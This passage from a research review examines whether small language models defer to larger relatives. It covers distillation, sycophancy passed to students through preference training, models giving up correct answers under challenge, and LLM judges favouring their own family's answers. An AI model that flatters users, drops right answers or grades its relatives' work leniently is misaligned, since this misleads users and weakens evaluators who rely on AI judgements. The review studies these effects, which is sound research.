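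Vicidomini concludes that distillation had no measurable effect on this property. The test was limited because all fourteen models had about 3 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a teacher of Llama-3.2-1B. It could show that models don't need distillation to develop the common arrangement, but not whether Llama-3.2-1B resembles its teachers. Another limitation is that TinyLlama learned from different text. Models from the same family had somewhat more similar arrangements than unrelated models (0.861 versus 0.786).

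These findings are compatible because the studies measured different properties. R1's students were trained on R1's sentences and reproduced its sentence patterns. Llama-3.2-1B was trained on its teachers' next-token probabilities, which need not determine how it organizes facts internally. Evidence that a teacher influenced one property is therefore only weak evidence that it influenced another, and none of these studies measured deference.

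### Looking for a before-and-after test

A search found no experiments that measured a student's conformity or sycophancy before and after ordinary distillation from a larger model of the same family. It also found none that compared how distilled and undistilled students respond to the same larger model in their family. The closest results come from other kinds of training or from models that differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of distillation.

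*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closest. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a student pairs of responses and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Here, one teacher model supplied the preferred responses and another the rejected ones. The team trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers, and drew both teachers in each pair from the same family. It then compared the students' sycophancy with

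$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R},$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the teachers behind the preferred and rejected responses. If the rates are 60% and 30%, the value is 0.69. If they are equal, it is zero, and if they are 30% and 60%, it is −0.69. This value correlated with the students' sycophancy after training, even though the data was not meant to teach sycophancy.

The result supports the idea that a student can learn to defer from its teacher. But DPO trains a student on the difference between two teachers' responses, while ordinary distillation trains it to match one teacher's probabilities. So a fairly sycophantic teacher could make a DPO student less sycophantic if the rejected responses came from a more sycophantic teacher. The study also looked at students agreeing with users, and didn't test whether they would switch to a teacher's answer after seeing it.

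In a comparison of two small models, the documented student, Llama-3.2-1B, showed no clear sign of yielding more. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a simulated challenge made Llama-3.2-1B abandon 43.1% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-1.5B abandon 41.8%. When the models had started out wrong, a similar challenge led them to the right answer in only 14.0% and 12.5% of cases, respectively. The two models differ in developer, training data and size, so their similar rates can't rule out an effect of distillation. How a model reacts to a challenge may also poorly predict how it reacts to a rival answer. Huang and Zhang found that the models most affected by challenges that stated the opposite answer were often not those most affected by challenges that didn't.

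Llama-3.2-3B's lower conformity to peers labelled Llama, in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, can't settle the question either, because that study had no undistilled twin.

A direct test should be feasible with existing methods. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures sycophancy at successive stages of training, and the same method could compare a student before and after distillation. To test whether the student copies the habit from its teacher, researchers would also need teachers that differ in how readily they yield. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) made such a set from a single base model. One teacher was trained to agree with users' incorrect statements and did so more than 90% of the time on new examples, another was trained to correct them, and the unmodified base model served as a control. Because the trained habits were extreme and deliberately introduced, a full study would also need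 ordinary large models as teachers.

Lu and Liu's design would provide an undistilled version of each student for comparison. For each student size, they trained one version on text alone and others with a teacher, using the same text in the same order and the same random seed. They measured only how well the models predicted text and answered questions. Researchers could test both versions with the teacher's answer, with the same answer from an unrelated model, and with no answer from another model. They should first use questions on which the two versions start with the same answer and are about equally confident in it, then repeat the test without matching confidence. If the distilled version switched answers more often than the undistilled one only in the second test, the likely cause would be its lower confidence in its original answers.

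## Whether models favour text that reads like their own

A small model is likely to find text from a larger model in its family easier to predict because they share training, and even more so if it was distilled from the larger model. If models also rate predictable text more highly, the small model could accept the larger model's answer more readily than an equally good answer from an unrelated model, even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote either one.

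The idea that models favour text like their own comes from research on models as judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers, and that models rated predictable text higher than human graders did, whether or not the model had written it. They concluded that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. That preference could extend to text from closely related models.

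### Four families judging one another

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. They collected one answer per family to each of 194 open-ended prompts. One judge from each family then compared every pair of answers to the same prompt in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders.

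A judge that often picks its own family's answers may simply be right, because some families write better answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

| Family that wrote the answers | Score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
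| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

The average difference was 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally when the quality of the answers was held constant. Without that control, the Qwen judge scored Qwen's answers 0.160 higher than other families' answers, while the Yi judge scored Yi's 0.004 lower, which would wrongly suggest that Qwen was biased and Yi was neutral.

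The preference could be stronger than 0.067, because the judge picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and those pairs count as neutral. Among the remaining pairs the difference was 0.211, but Qwen contributed many more of these than Gemma, so 0.211 isn't a corrected estimate.

These main results use the larger model in each family as the judge. Smaller judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, showed an average difference of 0.046, so the preference was not stronger in small models. The paper doesn't identify which size of model wrote the answers, so it can't show how small judges rate text from larger models in their family. It states that no judge graded its own text, but large and small judges seem to have read the same answers, so one of the two groups of judges may have graded its own.

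### How much predictability explains

To measure how predictable an answer was to a judge, Awuni and colleagues used the mean log-probability per token over its first 400 characters. For a text of $n$ tokens, this is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The mean was −0.69 for text from the judge's own family and −1.38 for text from other families. Since $e^{-0.69}\approx 0.50$ and $e^{-1.38}\approx 0.25$, the judge gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in same-family text and 25% in other text. (These are geometric averages.) Over ten tokens, that difference makes the same-family passage about 1,000 times as probable.

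They then fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \beta_{\text{same}}\,F + \beta_{\text{pred}}\,L + \text{controls}.$$

Here $s$ is the expected score of an answer, and $F$ is 1 if the answer comes from the judge's family and 0 otherwise. $L$ measures how much more predictable the answer is than the competing answer, in standard deviations. The controls include estimated quality, style and length.

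Without $L$, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, enough to raise an answer's expected score from 0.50 to 0.57 in an otherwise even contest. Including $L$ reduced the coefficient by 61% to 0.116, which would raise the score only to 0.53. The remaining effect was significant (p = 0.006), so predictability as measured by $L$ doesn't account for all of the preference.

Awuni and colleagues warn against reading the 61% as the share that predictability causes. In a nonlinear regression like this one, adding a variable can change the coefficients of other variables even if it is unrelated to them. This usually makes coefficients larger, so it probably doesn't explain the fall. Their more serious caveat is that a common cause could make same-family text both more predictable and more highly rated. For instance, two models trained on similar examples might both learn to open with a short summary,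 and the judge might also have learned to rate such openings highly. Making the opening less predictable would then lower the rating only if it also made the answer worse by the judge's standards.

Other studies suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 in size between preference and the difference in predictability. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variation.

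*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared answers of similar predictability. Judge models checked programs against individual tests, and the researchers measured how often a judge passed a program on a test the program had failed. They divided this error rate for the judge's own programs by the rate for unrelated models' programs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of programs most predictable to each judge, the ratio was still 1.48. This matching is rough, since a judge's own programs could still be the most predictable within that quarter. On medical answers, the same comparison gave a ratio of 1.03.

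Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those of its own that it didn't recognise. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a consistent result: replacing two words with synonyms made judges worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to changing familiarity while keeping the content fixed. But the synonyms could have worked by making the text less recognisable or less predictable, and the experiment concerned a model's own text, not text from other models in its family.

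### OpenAI and DeepSeek as judges

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *League of LLMs*, had eight models set programming problems for one another and score the solutions out of 100, with no model scoring its own solutions. The three OpenAI models gave solutions from their own family an average of 79.94 and other solutions 70.94, a significant gap (p = 0.027). The two DeepSeek models showed almost no gap, averaging 68.77 for their own family and 67.92 for others.

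Guo and colleagues suggest that shared training or style may explain the OpenAI result, but they also acknowledge that the OpenAI models may simply have solved the problems better. Their published averages allow a check, because they imply what the judges outside each family gave to the same solutions:

| Judges | Solutions by that family | Other solutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 79.94 | 70.94 | 9.00 |
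| All except OpenAI | 76.52 | 69.48 | 7.04 |
| DeepSeek | 68.77 | 67.92 | 0.85 |
| All except DeepSeek | 73.21 | 75.00 | −1.79 |

Judges from other companies also scored the OpenAI solutions about 7 points higher, so better solutions probably explain most of the 9-point gap, and family preference only about 2 points. Outside judges scored DeepSeek's solutions 1.79 points below the rest, while DeepSeek's own models scored them 0.85 above, a difference of 2.6 points. By this measure, DeepSeek judges favoured their family at least as much as OpenAI judges did, although the original comparison suggested the opposite.

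Both differences are small and could be due to chance, particularly for DeepSeek, which had only 70 scores within the family. The study also didn't measure predictability, so it can't show whether familiar text caused either difference.

### Do small judges prefer larger relatives?

A more recent study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), found a larger family effect with the answering models' names hidden. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Judges from one family ranked that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

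The 1.27 includes judges ranking their own answers, and Ansari and colleagues say that their analysis can't separate the two effects. The two averages together do allow a rough estimate. Let $a$ be the number of places by which a judge ranks its own answer above where other families' judges rank it, and let $b$ be the same number for its relative's answer. The family figure is the average of the two. The own-answer figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is its relative. So

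$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 1.27, \qquad a - \frac{b}{7} = 1.22.$$

Solving these gives $a \approx 1.4$ and $b \approx 1.2$, so judges favoured their relative's answer nearly as much as their own. Showing the models' names on 200 of the questions slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so names weren't the reason. Relatives may share a taste in writing or a sound view of what makes a good medical answer, and the planned physician review was incomplete. The estimate also combines stronger models judging weaker relatives with weaker models judging stronger ones.

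Pombal and colleagues' data are better suited to the question of size. They calculated the same error ratio for relatives, leaving out each judge's own answers. The judges below were the smallest or least capable in their families, so all their relatives were larger or more capable:

| Judge | Relatives judged | Programming | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 1.27 | 1.22 |
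| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B and 235B | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.70 | 0.91 |
| gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | 8.95 | 1.10 |

In programming, all four judges missed more failures in related models' work than in unrelated models' work. But the unrelated models included much weaker ones, whose failures are easier to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in programs that the twelve judges found hard to grade, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's. GPT-5's ability therefore probably explains much of the ratio of 8.95.

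The medical data allow a fairer comparison, because Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B did almost equally well there (57.2 and 57.1 out of 100, according to a panel of five large judges). The figures below show how far each small judge's score for a model was above or below the panel's, after adjusting for how lenient the small judge was in general:

| Small judge | Score for Gemma 3 12B | Score for Qwen3 30B |
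|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +8.5 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | −1.9 | −1.6 |

Gemma 3 4B favoured its larger relative over the equally able outsider by 10.5 points, while Qwen3 4B favoured its relative by only 0.3. Both judges graded the same two sets of answers, so the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. This preference is therefore not a general feature of small models. Gemma 3 4B is a distilled model, but the result doesn't show whether distillation was responsible, because there was no undistilled version to compare it with.

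### From rating an answer to giving up one's own

In a test of deference, the small model has already given an answer and must abandon it to defer, whereas a model judging two texts has no answer to abandon. The small model's own wording is probably at least as predictable to it as the larger model's, so if predictability decided the outcome, it would usually keep its own answer. It might still switch more often for a model of its own family than for one from another family, but a high rating for the related model's text wouldn't show that.

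When a peer gives only a letter, such as "C" on a multiple-choice question, the predictability of its answer is just the probability that the small model already assigns to C. Switching readily to C would therefore suggest only that the small model had low confidence in its first answer. A familiar style could matter only when the peer writes out its reasons.

A search found no study that measured whether more predictable reasons raise the switch rate. Researchers could test this with a score from *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far a text in the prompt moves a model's probabilities from its original answer towards a chosen one. They could write the same argument for the same answer in two ways, one more predictable to the small model than the other, and compare the scores. Human readers would need to confirm that the two versions were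 equally clear and convincing.

Such a test would also need to allow for the judge's uncertainty. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that some apparent self-preference arises because judges are unsure which answer is right. It replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how much of the preference remained. The equivalent here would be to replace a related model's wrong answer with one from a model in another family.

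The earlier experiments on influence give the predictability account little support. In the naming game, larger models won with random strings, which have no style to recognise. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, where the models exchanged written reasons, the large models were on average swayed less by small models from their own family than by models from other families. Any advantage from familiar wording must have been too small to make up for the small models' weaker arguments.
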